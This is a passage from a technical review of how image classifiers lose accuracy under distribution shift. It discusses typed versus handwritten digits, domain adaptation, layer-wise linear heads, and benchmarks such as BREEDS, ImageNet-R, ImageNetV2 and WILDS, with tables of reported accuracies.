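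Johansson and colleagues give an extreme example with points in a square centred on the origin. The label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Training points come from the upper left and lower right quarters, and new points from the other two. If an extractor keeps only the horizontal coordinate, the rule "1 if left of centre" is right on every training point but wrong on every new point. The horizontal coordinate has the same distribution in both populations. The first two terms of the bound are zero and η is 1. The vertical coordinate was the right one to keep, but this can't be determined from the training labels and the unlabelled new points.

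The example also shows that judging an extractor by how similar it makes the two populations look can be misleading, because merging their features can reduce D while increasing η.

### Why training discards information

Training changes the features only through their effect on the training loss. With cross-entropy and a linear head, the gradient of the loss with respect to φ(x) is

Wᵀ(p̂ − e_y)

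where p̂ is the list of ten predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 at the correct digit and 0 elsewhere. Once the network gives the correct digit a probability near 1, the difference p̂ − e_y is near zero, and the image hardly affects the features any more. A network with 99% accuracy on handwriting has reached this state for most of its training images.

In the invented example, the angle of the short piece matters for only 2% of the handwritten images at z, and a serif detector would help with none of them. Ordinary training does not directly penalise either feature, but 84 units can represent only a limited number of features. Many developers also add a penalty on large weights, which shrinks connections that do not reduce the loss.

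Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, review three related findings from earlier research:

- Gradient starvation: a network that has learned a simple cue has little error left from which to learn other cues.
- Neural collapse: the features of each class in the last layer contract towards the class average, so differences within a class disappear.
- The tunnel effect: early layers make the classes linearly separable, and later layers compress the result, which lowers accuracy on shifted data.

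In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) present a tool that shows, side by side, the original and shifted images to which a unit responds most strongly. They trained a network on MNIST with a separate colour for each digit, so the network could identify each digit by colour alone, without learning its shape. Many units in the layer before the head then responded more to colour than to shape. One unit responded most strongly to green 0s. When the researchers reassigned the colours among the digits, it responded to other digits instead, at up to 91% of its original peak.

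Sarkar and colleagues also examined a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified a sketch of a soccer ball as a honeycomb, and the units most active for the sketch also respond to honeycombs in photographs. Presumably the network had learned from photographs to recognize balls by other properties, so it associated the outlined hexagons with a honeycomb. These cases illustrate the mechanism, but they don't show how common it is because the researchers selected them.

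### Where in the network the shift enters

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured the loss in accuracy layer by layer. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two groups of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of one network, froze them and trained new upper layers on the other group's classes. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly when they copied the first three layers, and more when they copied four to seven.

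In their control experiment, they copied and froze layers from a network already trained on the *same* classes, and accuracy still fell when the cut was in the middle of the network. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and training new upper layers did not restore that match. This effect accounted for most of the loss at layers three to five, while specialised features accounted for most of it at layers six and seven. Frozen features can therefore perform poorly even when they haven't discarded the information needed. Their transfer experiment changed the classes rather than the rendering, so it is only indirect evidence about typed digits.

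Changes in rendering seem to affect the early layers first. Cohen, Shulman and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Dynamic Networks for Covariate Shift Robustness*, trained a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then fine-tuned it on corrupted versions of the photographs, one block of layers at a time with the others frozen, and compared the block's features before and after. As a reference, they also compared networks trained from different random starting points. Relative to this reference, fine-tuning changed the features most in the early blocks. However, a large gap is possible only where the reference networks closely resemble each other, and the researchers concentrated on those blocks.

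A different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning only the first few layers worked best for image corruptions, but that the best layers to tune depended on the type of shift.

Uselis and Oh appear to contradict this, since they found that the layer just before the head was the most sensitive to shift for minority groups. They measured something else, though. Their score for a layer and a subgroup is

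sensitivity = |1 − dist(training, test) / dist(training, training)|

where dist is the mean squared distance between the feature vectors of two sets of images. The score is zero if test images lie as far from the training images as those lie from each other. It shows where shifted images end up farthest from familiar ones, whereas Cohen and colleagues looked at which layers change most in adapting to the shift. Both results can hold if the shift enters in the early layers and the later layers magnify it.

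Uselis and Oh also fitted linear heads to different layers of frozen networks, which helps separate the causes of error. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, contains land birds and water birds on backgrounds that usually match the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst.

| Layer of a ResNet-50 | Head fitted on original data | Head fitted on shifted data |
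|---|---|---|
| Last before the head | 79.4% | 93.9% |
| One layer earlier | 86.7% | 94.0% |

The two layers perform equally well with labels from the shifted data. The last layer therefore lost no usable information from the layer below it, and the 79.4% came from a head that used the features badly.

On a coloured version of MNIST in which the relation between colour and label changes, however, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 16.8 points even with labelled data from the shifted distribution, so the last layer had lost information or made it harder for a linear head to use. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the differences on three data sets ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points.

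Even when Uselis and Oh fitted the heads on original data only, they used labelled shifted images to choose the layer. A developer with no typed labels could not choose it the same way. The gains were also small for changes of style, at about 2 points on silhouettes and 0.34 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and other renditions.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) extended these comparisons to larger models in *Layer by layer, module by module*. They fitted heads to every layer of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The final layers did worse as the shift grew, but when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the new data, the last layer did best. They did not measure shift directly but ranked the data sets by the fine-tuned network's accuracy, so a data set that is simply difficult would count as strongly shifted.

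On sketches, a head on the wide activation inside a layer reached 34.9%, against 33.0% for a head on the layer's usual output. The wide activation has four times as many values as the output, so some of the gain may come from the larger head.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 15 models and 18 data sets in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. The gain from using the best position instead of the usual final output was larger on data sets where the models did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 99.7% has almost no room to improve. The researchers chose the best position by its test accuracy, so the gains are upper limits.

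Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of typed digits. They fitted heads on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best layer came earlier in the network and its advantage grew. Across all 18 data sets, though, the final layer was still most often the best. On sketches, choosing the best position improved three newer models by only 1.0 to 2.8 points, and a head on the activation in the final layer was enough to get all of that gain.

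None of these experiments compares typed with handwritten digits. The even edges and uniform strokes of typed digits are low-level differences, like the corruptions. A flag on a 1 is a difference in shape, which is more likely to matter in the later layers. Moving the head to an earlier layer might therefore help with some typed digits, but it is hardly a general solution.

### Measuring the misspecification of a linear head

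The theory in the previous section assumed that some predictor comes within ε of the truth at every input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) give a simple way to measure such an ε on real images in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*. They study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees the reward only for its choice. In their experiment, the learner receives the features of one cat image and one dog image and has to choose the cat.

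The features are 512 numbers per image, produced by a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues scaled each feature vector to length 1, labelled cats 1 and dogs 0, and fitted a linear function to all 25,000 images by least squares. For each image, the distance between the function's output and the label measures how badly the linear model fits. Since a clear photograph shows either a cat or a dog, the true probability is 0 or 1, and the distance reflects misspecification rather than noise in the labels.

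| Distance from label at most | Cats | Dogs | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,316 | 10,511 | 83.3% |
| 0.1 | 3,182 | 3,248 | 25.7% |
| 0.05 | 2,408 | 2,442 | 19.4% |
| 0.01 | 1,886 | 1,905 | 15.2% |

Rounding the output gives the right label when the distance is below 0.5, so this linear function classifies about 83% of the images correctly. For the other 17%, it is off by at least half the distance between the two labels. Least squares minimises the average squared distance, not the largest distance, so another linear function could have a smaller worst-case error. A different linear head on these features might also exceed 83% accuracy.

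The measured distances are large by the standards of the theory. Zhang and colleagues prove that their bandit problem is efficiently learnable when the misspecification is below roughly Δ/√d, ignoring constants and logarithms, where Δ is the smallest difference in reward between the best option and a worse one. Here Δ is 1 and d is 512, so the threshold is about 0.044, and fewer than one image in five falls below it. To test their method, the researchers kept only the images below a chosen distance. The method did worse with a limit of 0.5 than with limits below 0.1, so the favourable results apply to a selected minority of the images.

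A developer could apply the same measurement to digits, with ten linear functions instead of one, and compute the distances separately for typed and handwritten images. Fitting the functions once to the mixture and once to each population would show how much of the misspecification comes from sharing a head. The developer would need labelled typed images, because at a vector like z the fit would look nearly perfect from the handwritten images alone.

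## Measurements on typed and handwritten characters

No one seems to have published results for a network trained on MNIST and tested on the typed digits of Typography-MNIST, although both datasets are free and share a format. Magre and Brown report no such test. It also appears that no one has mixed typed digits into handwritten ones to make a model misspecified. The available evidence comes from similar pairs of populations, where something else, such as the background or the scanner, usually changes along with the rendering.

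The accuracies below all date from before 2025, come mostly from small convolutional networks, and are best read as historical results. Large pretrained models may well lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data. But the problem persists, and in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, Garrido Munoz (2025) calls the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data in that field remarkable and largely unexplored.

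### Font digits, house numbers and MNIST

The closest figures for digits come from *Incremental Unsupervised Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2020). The researchers trained networks with two or three convolutional layers on one digit set and tested them on another, after resizing every image to 28 by 28 pixels. They used two handwritten sets, MNIST and MNIST-M, and two typed ones:

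- The font digits are about 500,000 images that Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) generated from Windows fonts for *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They show numbers of one to three digits and vary in position, orientation, colour and blur.
- The house numbers, known as SVHN, are cropped from Google Street View photographs. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) describes them as printed. Several digits may appear in one image, and the correct label is that of the central one.

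| Trained on | Tested on | Unadapted | Adapted | Trained on the test population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Font digits | 32.1% | 44.7% | 99.3% |
| Font digits | MNIST | 60.0% | 89.4% | 98.9% |
| MNIST | House numbers | 16.3% | 31.3% | 90.9% |
| House numbers | MNIST | 59.0% | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Font digits | House numbers | 85.2% | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| House numbers | Font digits | 88.4% | 89.6% | 99.3% |
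| MNIST | MNIST-M | 55.7% | 78.7% | 97.3% |
| MNIST-M | MNIST | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% |

The adapted networks also received unlabelled images from the test population, and their training made the features of the two populations hard to tell apart. The last column shows how well a network can perform when trained with labels from the test population.

A network fitted on MNIST correctly classifies 98.9% of handwritten digits but only 32.1% of font digits. If one image in ten were a font digit, its overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 98.9 + 0.1 × 32.1 = 92.2%. Someone who looked only at this average would see a moderate decline, even though the network misclassified about two thirds of the font digits.

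These tests used whole networks, so the losses combine the effects of the features and the head. To compare several methods on an equal footing, Ganin and colleagues also kept the learned features and replaced only the head, the network's last layer, with a linear support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier. Accuracy on the new population stayed about the same, presumably because both heads learned from the same labels. The result doesn't show how accurate a head fitted to labels from the new population would be.

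The adapted figures are less certain than the others. The 2020 researchers appear to have chosen settings for each pair using labels from the test population, which a developer in this position would not have. They also judged that their version of the method roughly matched the original, but the match is loose. For house numbers to MNIST they obtained 67.1%, compared with the 73.9% they quote from Ganin and colleagues. For font digits to house numbers, their adaptation closed 36% of the gap between the unadapted and target-trained networks. Ganin and colleagues had reported closing almost 80% of the gap, and an earlier version of their work, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), reported about two thirds.

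### How much of the loss is background

Typed and handwritten digits in the MNIST format both have a plain black background, unlike the font digits and house numbers. The 32.1% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for the office's forms.

MNIST-M, with its photographic backgrounds, shows what a background can do by itself. Ganin and colleagues combined digit and photograph pixel by pixel:

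output = |digit − photograph|

The stroke is then a piece of the photograph with its colours inverted. The digits have the same shapes, sizes and positions as in MNIST, and people find the images only slightly harder to read. The MNIST-trained network still lost 41.6 points compared with a network trained on MNIST-M. In the other direction the loss was 1.0 point, because networks trained on busy backgrounds also work well on a plain one.

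The background also goes from varied to plain in the step from typed digits to MNIST, where the network trained on font digits lost 38.9 points and the one trained on house numbers lost 39.9. If the change of background accounts for about one point, nearly all of this loss must have another cause. The two typed populations also transfer fairly well to each other, with losses of 5.8 and 10.9 points, even though one consists of photographs and the other of computer-generated images. Typed and handwritten digits therefore seem to differ substantially in ways unrelated to the background.

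The researchers' results for MNIST-M and the font digits support this. A network trained on MNIST-M reached 46.3% on the font digits, compared with 32.1% for one trained on plain MNIST. Training on varied backgrounds recovered 14.2 of the 67.2 points lost.

The 53-point gap reflects more than typefaces, since the font digits are also tilted and shifted and often have neighbouring characters. *Maximizing Information in Domain-Invariant Representation Improves Transfer Learning* (2023) lists similar differences between house numbers and MNIST, with distinct digit shapes as well as extra digits and blur in the photographs. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) attributes the low accuracies on house numbers mainly to the extra digits. A network trained on MNIST-M would probably do better than 46.3% on plain, upright, centred typed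 digits, but these experiments don't measure how much better.

There is a little evidence about which features carry over between typed and handwritten characters. *A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes* (2020) compared two networks of the same design, one for house numbers and one for MNIST. For the digit 8, the units that detect circles were the most similar in the two networks. One of the more important units in the MNIST network detected long, free curves, which are common in handwriting. This evidence comes from inspecting a single digit by eye, but it fits the idea that some features of handwriting are of little use for type.

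### Framing can do as much damage

MNIST and USPS are both handwritten, so whatever a classifier loses between them has nothing to do with type. In *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation*, Kouw and colleagues fitted classifiers directly to the pixels of the resized images, with 14,000 digits from MNIST and 9,298 from USPS. They reported error rates, which correspond to these accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Logistic regression fitted on the test population |
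|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | USPS | 25.3% | 47.8% | 94.5% |
| USPS | MNIST | 23.0% | 23.4% | 76.6% |

The support vector machine here has curved boundaries between classes, unlike the linear one above. A linear classifier on pixels depends heavily on where the ink is. USPS digits fill more of the grid than MNIST digits, and the weights that logistic regression learned from USPS formed a noisy pattern. Kouw and colleagues fitted a version that gives less weight to pixels rarely inked in MNIST. This version made little use of the outer pixels, and accuracy on MNIST rose from 23.0% to 31.6%. The correction recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy, so either it was crude or the two sets differ in other ways as well.

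Convolutional networks should be less affected by a change of framing, but they are still affected. In the 2024 analysis of digit pairs, adapting a network trained on MNIST to USPS raised its accuracy on USPS by 25.8 percentage points. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the unadapted network classified at most 74.2% of USPS digits correctly.

If a form-reading system's preprocessing crops typed fields differently from handwritten ones, the two sets of images would differ in framing as well as in how the characters are rendered. The developer might then blame the typeface for errors that a different crop would remove.

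### Printed and handwritten Chinese characters

The largest direct comparison of type and handwriting uses Chinese characters. In *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) built PaHCC, a dataset of 1,000 common characters with 280,647 printed images from 280 fonts and 715,831 scans of handwriting by 720 writers. They sorted the fonts into three groups: standard, distorted and imitating handwriting.

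Their main experiments used 100 of the characters and a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. They trained it only on printed images and chose its settings without looking at the test population.

| Fonts in training | Tested on | Grey images | Black-and-white images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and distorted | Fonts imitating handwriting | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| Standard and imitating handwriting | Distorted fonts | 91.8% | 91.2% |
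| Distorted and imitating handwriting | Standard fonts | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| All three | Real handwriting | 16.4% | 60.6% |

The network was accurate on new fonts, but its accuracy fell sharply on real handwriting. Much of the drop came from differences in shading rather than in the shapes of the characters. In the printed images, every stroke is about the same shade of grey, while in the handwriting scans the shade varies with the ink and the pen. When Zhang and colleagues reduced every pixel to black or white, accuracy on handwriting rose by 44 points, and accuracy on new fonts barely changed. They conclude that the network had relied on pixel statistics instead of the structure of the characters.

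A loss of roughly 40 points remains even with black-and-white images. Some of it must come from how people form and join strokes, but framing may contribute here too, because Zhang and colleagues kept the original relative sizes of the handwritten images. They also don't report results for a network trained on handwriting, which would show how legible the scans are.

Ordinary training reached 63.7% accuracy on black-and-white handwriting with all 1,000 characters, up from 60.6% with 100. The paper describes a slight decline on the larger task for every method it tested, but its table shows this rise for ordinary training. The full set has ten times as many training images, which may have outweighed the difficulty of choosing among ten times as many characters. Of 18 training methods, the best reached 77.3% on 100 characters and 71.7% on 1,000.

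The same problem with shades of grey could affect digits. Typed digits have evenly filled strokes, whereas the grey levels of MNIST digits depend on the original scans and their rescaling. A developer can check this easily by converting both populations to black and white and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy on typed digits rises sharply, as it did for Chinese characters, the network was relying on shading.

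### Shapes, writers and scanners

Only one experiment goes from typed to handwritten digits in the plain MNIST format, and it uses Indian scripts. In *Fonts-2-Handwriting*, Prabhu, Han and colleagues (2019) worked with Kannada, Tamil, Gujarati, Malayalam and Devanagari, which have their own numerals. They started from a single font image of each digit in each script, distorted these images at random to imitate an unsteady hand, and trained a generative network on the results to produce more. The final training set had 80,000 distorted images and 60,000 generated ones.

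A small convolutional network trained on these images correctly classified 60% to 75% of handwritten digits, depending on the script. The handwritten set had 1,280 images per script.

Some of the errors come from digits whose handwritten shape differs from the one in the font. The Gujarati 6 is one such digit, and the network recognised 0.7% of the handwritten 6s. Bending the font's 6 cannot produce the handwritten shape. After the researchers added 280 real handwritten images to the training data, accuracy on that digit rose to 95%. Some Latin digits have milder differences of this kind, such as the open and closed 4.

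But the fonts account for only part of the loss. *Kannada-MNIST* (Prabhu, 2019), a companion study, trained the same kind of network on 60,000 handwritten Kannada digits and tested it on what appears to be the same set of 1,280 Kannada images, all written by one person. It reached 83.7% accuracy, so even a network trained on handwriting lost 16 points on this writer. If the font-trained network scored between 60% and 75% on Kannada, as it did on the scripts in general, training on fonts lowered accuracy by roughly another 9 to 24 points.

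The main experiment in the companion study changes the writers and the equipment but not the rendering. Prabhu collected digits from 65 volunteers in Bangalore who use the script every day. With training and test images drawn at random from the same people, accuracy was above 99%. He also tried a harder split, with 47 writers for training and 8 others for testing. He picked these eight because a network trained on MNIST performed worst on their 0s, 3s and 7s. The Kannada 0 is the ordinary 0, and the Kannada 3 and 7 resemble an ordinary 2. Accuracy on this split fell only to about 97%.

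Another 10,240 digits came from eight volunteers in California, many of whom had never seen the script. They wrote on smaller sheets, and Prabhu used a different scanner. The same network classified 76.2% of these digits correctly.

The writers' inexperience can't explain all of the drop in accuracy. The volunteers had presumably been writing 0s all their lives, but the share of 0s that the network recognised fell from 91.3% on the Bangalore test set to 60.7% on the volunteers' digits. Prabhu looked at misclassified digits in the single-writer set, which he scanned on the same model of scanner, and found stray pixels and broken strokes in many of them. Most still looked like the right digit to a human.

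The drop in accuracy also depends on the set of labels the network was trained to distinguish. An MNIST-trained network labelled every 0 in the single-writer set correctly, while the Kannada-trained network labelled only about 60% of them correctly. The Kannada-trained network was also trained on plenty of handwriting, but it had to distinguish the 0 from a different set of nine shapes.

The drop of about 21 points between Bangalore and California is comparable to the extra drop from learning from fonts. A developer who scans typed forms on one machine and handwritten forms on another could therefore measure a large drop that would have occurred even if all the forms were handwritten.

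### Whether the loss is symmetric

A network trained on font digits reached 60.0% accuracy on MNIST, but one trained on MNIST reached only 32.1% on font digits. The gap was even larger with house numbers in place of font digits. The 2014 paper on adaptation attributes this larger gap to the diversity of the house numbers, which prepares a network for more kinds of images.

The 2020 results can help test this explanation, because MNIST-M contains the same handwriting as MNIST but with varied backgrounds. If typed digits were inherently the better training set, the asymmetry should remain when MNIST-M replaces MNIST. The following table gives the points lost compared with a network trained on the test population.

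| Populations | Handwritten to typed | Typed to handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and font digits | 67.2 | 38.9 |
| MNIST-M and font digits | 53.0 | 55.5 |
| MNIST and house numbers | 74.7 | 39.9 |
| MNIST-M and house numbers | 58.0 | 53.9 |

The asymmetry almost disappears when typed and handwritten characters both have varied backgrounds, because handwriting then becomes a better training set and a harder test. So the large difference between the two directions came mostly from the plain background of MNIST and had little to do with type and handwriting themselves. Each figure is a single reported accuracy without an error range, so the remaining differences of 2.5 and 4.1 points may well be noise.

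In the MNIST format, neither typed nor handwritten digits have varied backgrounds, so the variety of the strokes matters instead. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Chinese fonts, training on distorted fonts and imitation handwriting gave 99.6% on standard fonts, while training on standard and distorted fonts gave 90.1% on imitation handwriting. Going from irregular shapes to regular ones was easier. By analogy, a network trained on handwriting might lose less on typed digits than a network trained on typed digits would lose on handwriting. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a handwriting-trained network on print.

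Variety in the training data is not enough on its own. When Zhang and colleagues added fonts that imitate handwriting to a training set of standard and distorted fonts, accuracy on real handwriting rose for every method. Adding standard or distorted fonts to a set that already contained the imitations lowered accuracy for ordinary training. Similarly, half a million handwritten digits would vary widely in their slants and loops but contain hardly any serifs.

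## Measurements on photographs, drawings and unseen subtypes

Researchers have tested far more networks on photographs than on typed and handwritten characters, and many of these tests start from ImageNet, whose thousand classes range from dog breeds to kitchen utensils. After training a network on ImageNet, researchers may test it on an unfamiliar breed, on drawings, or on new photographs gathered in the same way as the originals. Accuracy drops by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than fifty.

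### New subtypes of a known class

A typed 7, much like an unfamiliar breed of dog, is a new subtype with the same class label. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built test sets of this kind from ImageNet. All the images come from one collection, so the way people gathered and labelled them doesn't change with the subtype.

They started from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that includes ImageNet's classes. WordNet groups some things by function instead of appearance (umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings"), its dog branch is 25 times as large as its cat branch, and an entry can have several parents. Santurkar and colleagues edited the hierarchy by hand until entries at the same depth were about equally specific and each had one parent. To make a task, they then:

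- chose a depth and took the entries there as classes, such as "dog" or "fence"
- drew an equal number of ImageNet classes from beneath each entry to serve as its subtypes
- split these subtypes at random into two halves, a source half for training and a target half for testing

In one task, networks learn the class "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, then are tested on whether they recognise Great Pyrenees and papillons as dogs. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on all four tasks. The number in each task's name is its number of classes.

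| Task | Training subtypes per class | Source | Target | Target, head retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

The network loses between 29 and 46 points on the new subtypes. The drop is smallest where training covered ten subtypes per class, which might mean variety helps. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks, because they also differ in the number of classes and images per class.

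People handle unseen subtypes much better than networks do. Annotators saw 20 source images from each of two classes, without the class names, and then sorted 12 new images into the two groups. They were only slightly less accurate on target subtypes than on source subtypes, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choice, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on source images but less accurate on target images. The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because an adult who groups a papillon with bloodhounds has already seen many other dogs, and hiding the class names doesn't remove that experience.

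The last column of the table corresponds to the typed-only head in the earlier test for causes of error. Santurkar and colleagues kept the extractor fixed and retrained the head on labelled target images, which recovered 58% to 81% of the lost accuracy but left it 6 to 12 points below the source accuracy. Because they split the subtypes at random, a network trained entirely on target images should reach about the source accuracy, and such networks did beat the retrained heads. The shortfall is therefore a rough estimate of the accuracy lost because the extractor discarded information or left it in a form that a linear head cannot use. It is probably a slight underestimate, because the researchers chose the learning rate for retraining by its test accuracy. They fitted these heads to target images alone, so the results don't show whether one head could work for both source and target images.

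A further experiment used easier splits, with closely related subtypes in the two halves, and harder splits, with distant ones. Target accuracy was considerably lower on the harder splits before retraining, but about the same on all splits afterwards. The extractor had kept about as much useful information about distant subtypes as about close ones, so the extra errors came from the head.

Teaching a network the class hierarchy seems to help only a little. In *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021) added labels for the broader groups above each class, which raised accuracy by at most 3% on tasks of this kind.

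### Drawings, paintings and toys

ImageNet is well suited to testing classifiers on new renderings because its makers told annotators to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. They searched mainly Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators then picked out the correct examples, and graduate students checked the labels.

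The following accuracies, converted from their error rates, are for photographs and renditions of the same 200 classes.

| Network | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| with pretraining on about 10 times as many labelled images | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| with artwork styles applied to training photographs | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| with two kinds of strong image distortion (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 92.0% | 46.8% |
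| with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% |

The plain ResNet-50 loses 56 points. Ten times as much labelled data recovered hardly any of this, presumably because the additional images were also photographs. Training with the distortions recovered more, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that these networks rely heavily on natural textures, which the distortions make less reliable. Including some images in the new rendering in the training set can also help, as *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020) found with 25% or 50% paintings.

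The 56-point loss is hard to break down by cause because texture, colour, outline and background all change between a photograph and a cartoon. The objects differ too. As *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes, the renditions have no direct photographic counterparts, so researchers have to use ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes as the baseline. In an experiment that partly isolates the background, *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports gains of about 2 to 6 points on ImageNet-R from altering the backgrounds of training photographs. If that is a fair guide, backgrounds account for only a small part of the loss.

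ImageNet-Sketch covers all thousand ImageNet classes but contains only sketches. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built the set by searching Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, restricting the results to black and white, and removing irrelevant images by hand. They aimed for 50 images per class and added flipped and rotated copies to classes that had fewer.

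AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured its accuracy on ImageNet's own photographs at 56.5% in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Some of its errors on sketches suggest that it relies on small patches of the image. It called a stethoscope a hook, a tricycle a safety pin and, with a probability of 74%, an Afghan hound a mop. Wang and colleagues picked these examples because their own method got them right, so the examples are not a random sample of AlexNet's errors.

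That method penalises a network if its early layers can predict the class from a small patch, and it raised accuracy on sketches to just 13.1%. The new network got 1,617 sketches right that AlexNet had got wrong, and 1,098 wrong that AlexNet had got right, so the predictions changed more than the overall accuracy did. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) raised accuracy from a baseline of 10.3% to 18.1% by passing training photographs through random filters. Both methods weaken the link between local texture and label, but neither recovers most of the accuracy lost on sketches.

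Results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R aren't independent evidence. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-R includes line drawings from an earlier collection, probably ImageNet-Sketch.

A method that improves accuracy on a new rendering can lower it on new subtypes. Hendrycks and colleagues gained 5.4 points on ImageNet-R by applying artwork styles to training photographs. On Living-17, training a ResNet-18 on stylised images lowered its target accuracy from 58.2% to 44.0%, and Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be a useful cue there. Accuracy on familiar images fell by 13 points on Living-17 but by only 1 point in the ImageNet-R experiment, so the stylisation was probably stronger on Living-17.

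### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

Accuracy can fall even on a new test set carefully collected to match the original population. Recht and colleagues made ImageNetV2, a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, by following the original procedure. They took images from Flickr, which the makers of ImageNet had also used, limited them to a similar upload period, and gave annotators the original instructions.

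Every network did worse, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Chance. With 10,000 images, the margin of error is at most about 1 point, so chance is far too small a factor.
- Overuse of the old test set. Researchers had tuned their networks on it for years, which could have inflated the old scores. Newer networks should then lose more than older ones, but they lost slightly less.
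- A difference between the two populations. By keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, Recht and colleagues could reproduce the old accuracies almost exactly.

They therefore attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was built and estimated a drop of only 3.6% after correcting for it. On either figure, overuse of the test set is a minor problem, as Yadav and Bottou found with MNIST.

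A new collection can lower accuracy by up to 14 points without any new rendering or subtype, because people selected the images slightly differently. That is much less than the 56-point loss on ImageNet-R, but it would be a large share of a 20-point loss. BREEDS avoids this problem by using one collection throughout.

### New hospitals, cameras and countries

WILDS is a set of benchmarks taken from practical applications, in which the new population comes from a different place, time or instrument. In one of them, Camelyon17, the network classifies small images of breast tissue by whether they contain tumour. The test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue.

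In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task. Among those with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large even when they averaged each design's results over ten training runs.

In another WILDS task, iWildCam, networks identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras, and the test pictures come from cameras in new locations. The test pictures therefore differ from the training pictures in angle, lighting and background all at once. A third task, FMoW, uses satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2013, the test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the world region where accuracy is lowest. Any loss there could come from the passage of time, geography or both.

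Hendrycks and colleagues designed a data set of shop fronts to avoid this kind of mixture. They trained networks on 200,000 Google Street View images from the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set changed only one factor, either the year, the camera or the country. The error rate roughly doubled on images from France. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the different architecture and shop design there, and they found no conspicuous, consistent visual sign of the year or the camera. None of the training methods they tried helped much with the change of country.

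So changing the camera doesn't always matter much, though changing the writers, paper and scanner did in Prabhu's Kannada experiment. The effect probably depends more on how the instruments differ than on the replacement itself.

### Accuracy on the line

Camelyon17 is unusual, because on many other pairs of populations, accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on new ones very well. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, plotting each model's accuracy on the new population against its accuracy on the familiar one. The points fell close to a straight line below the diagonal, so accuracy on the new population was lower but predictable.

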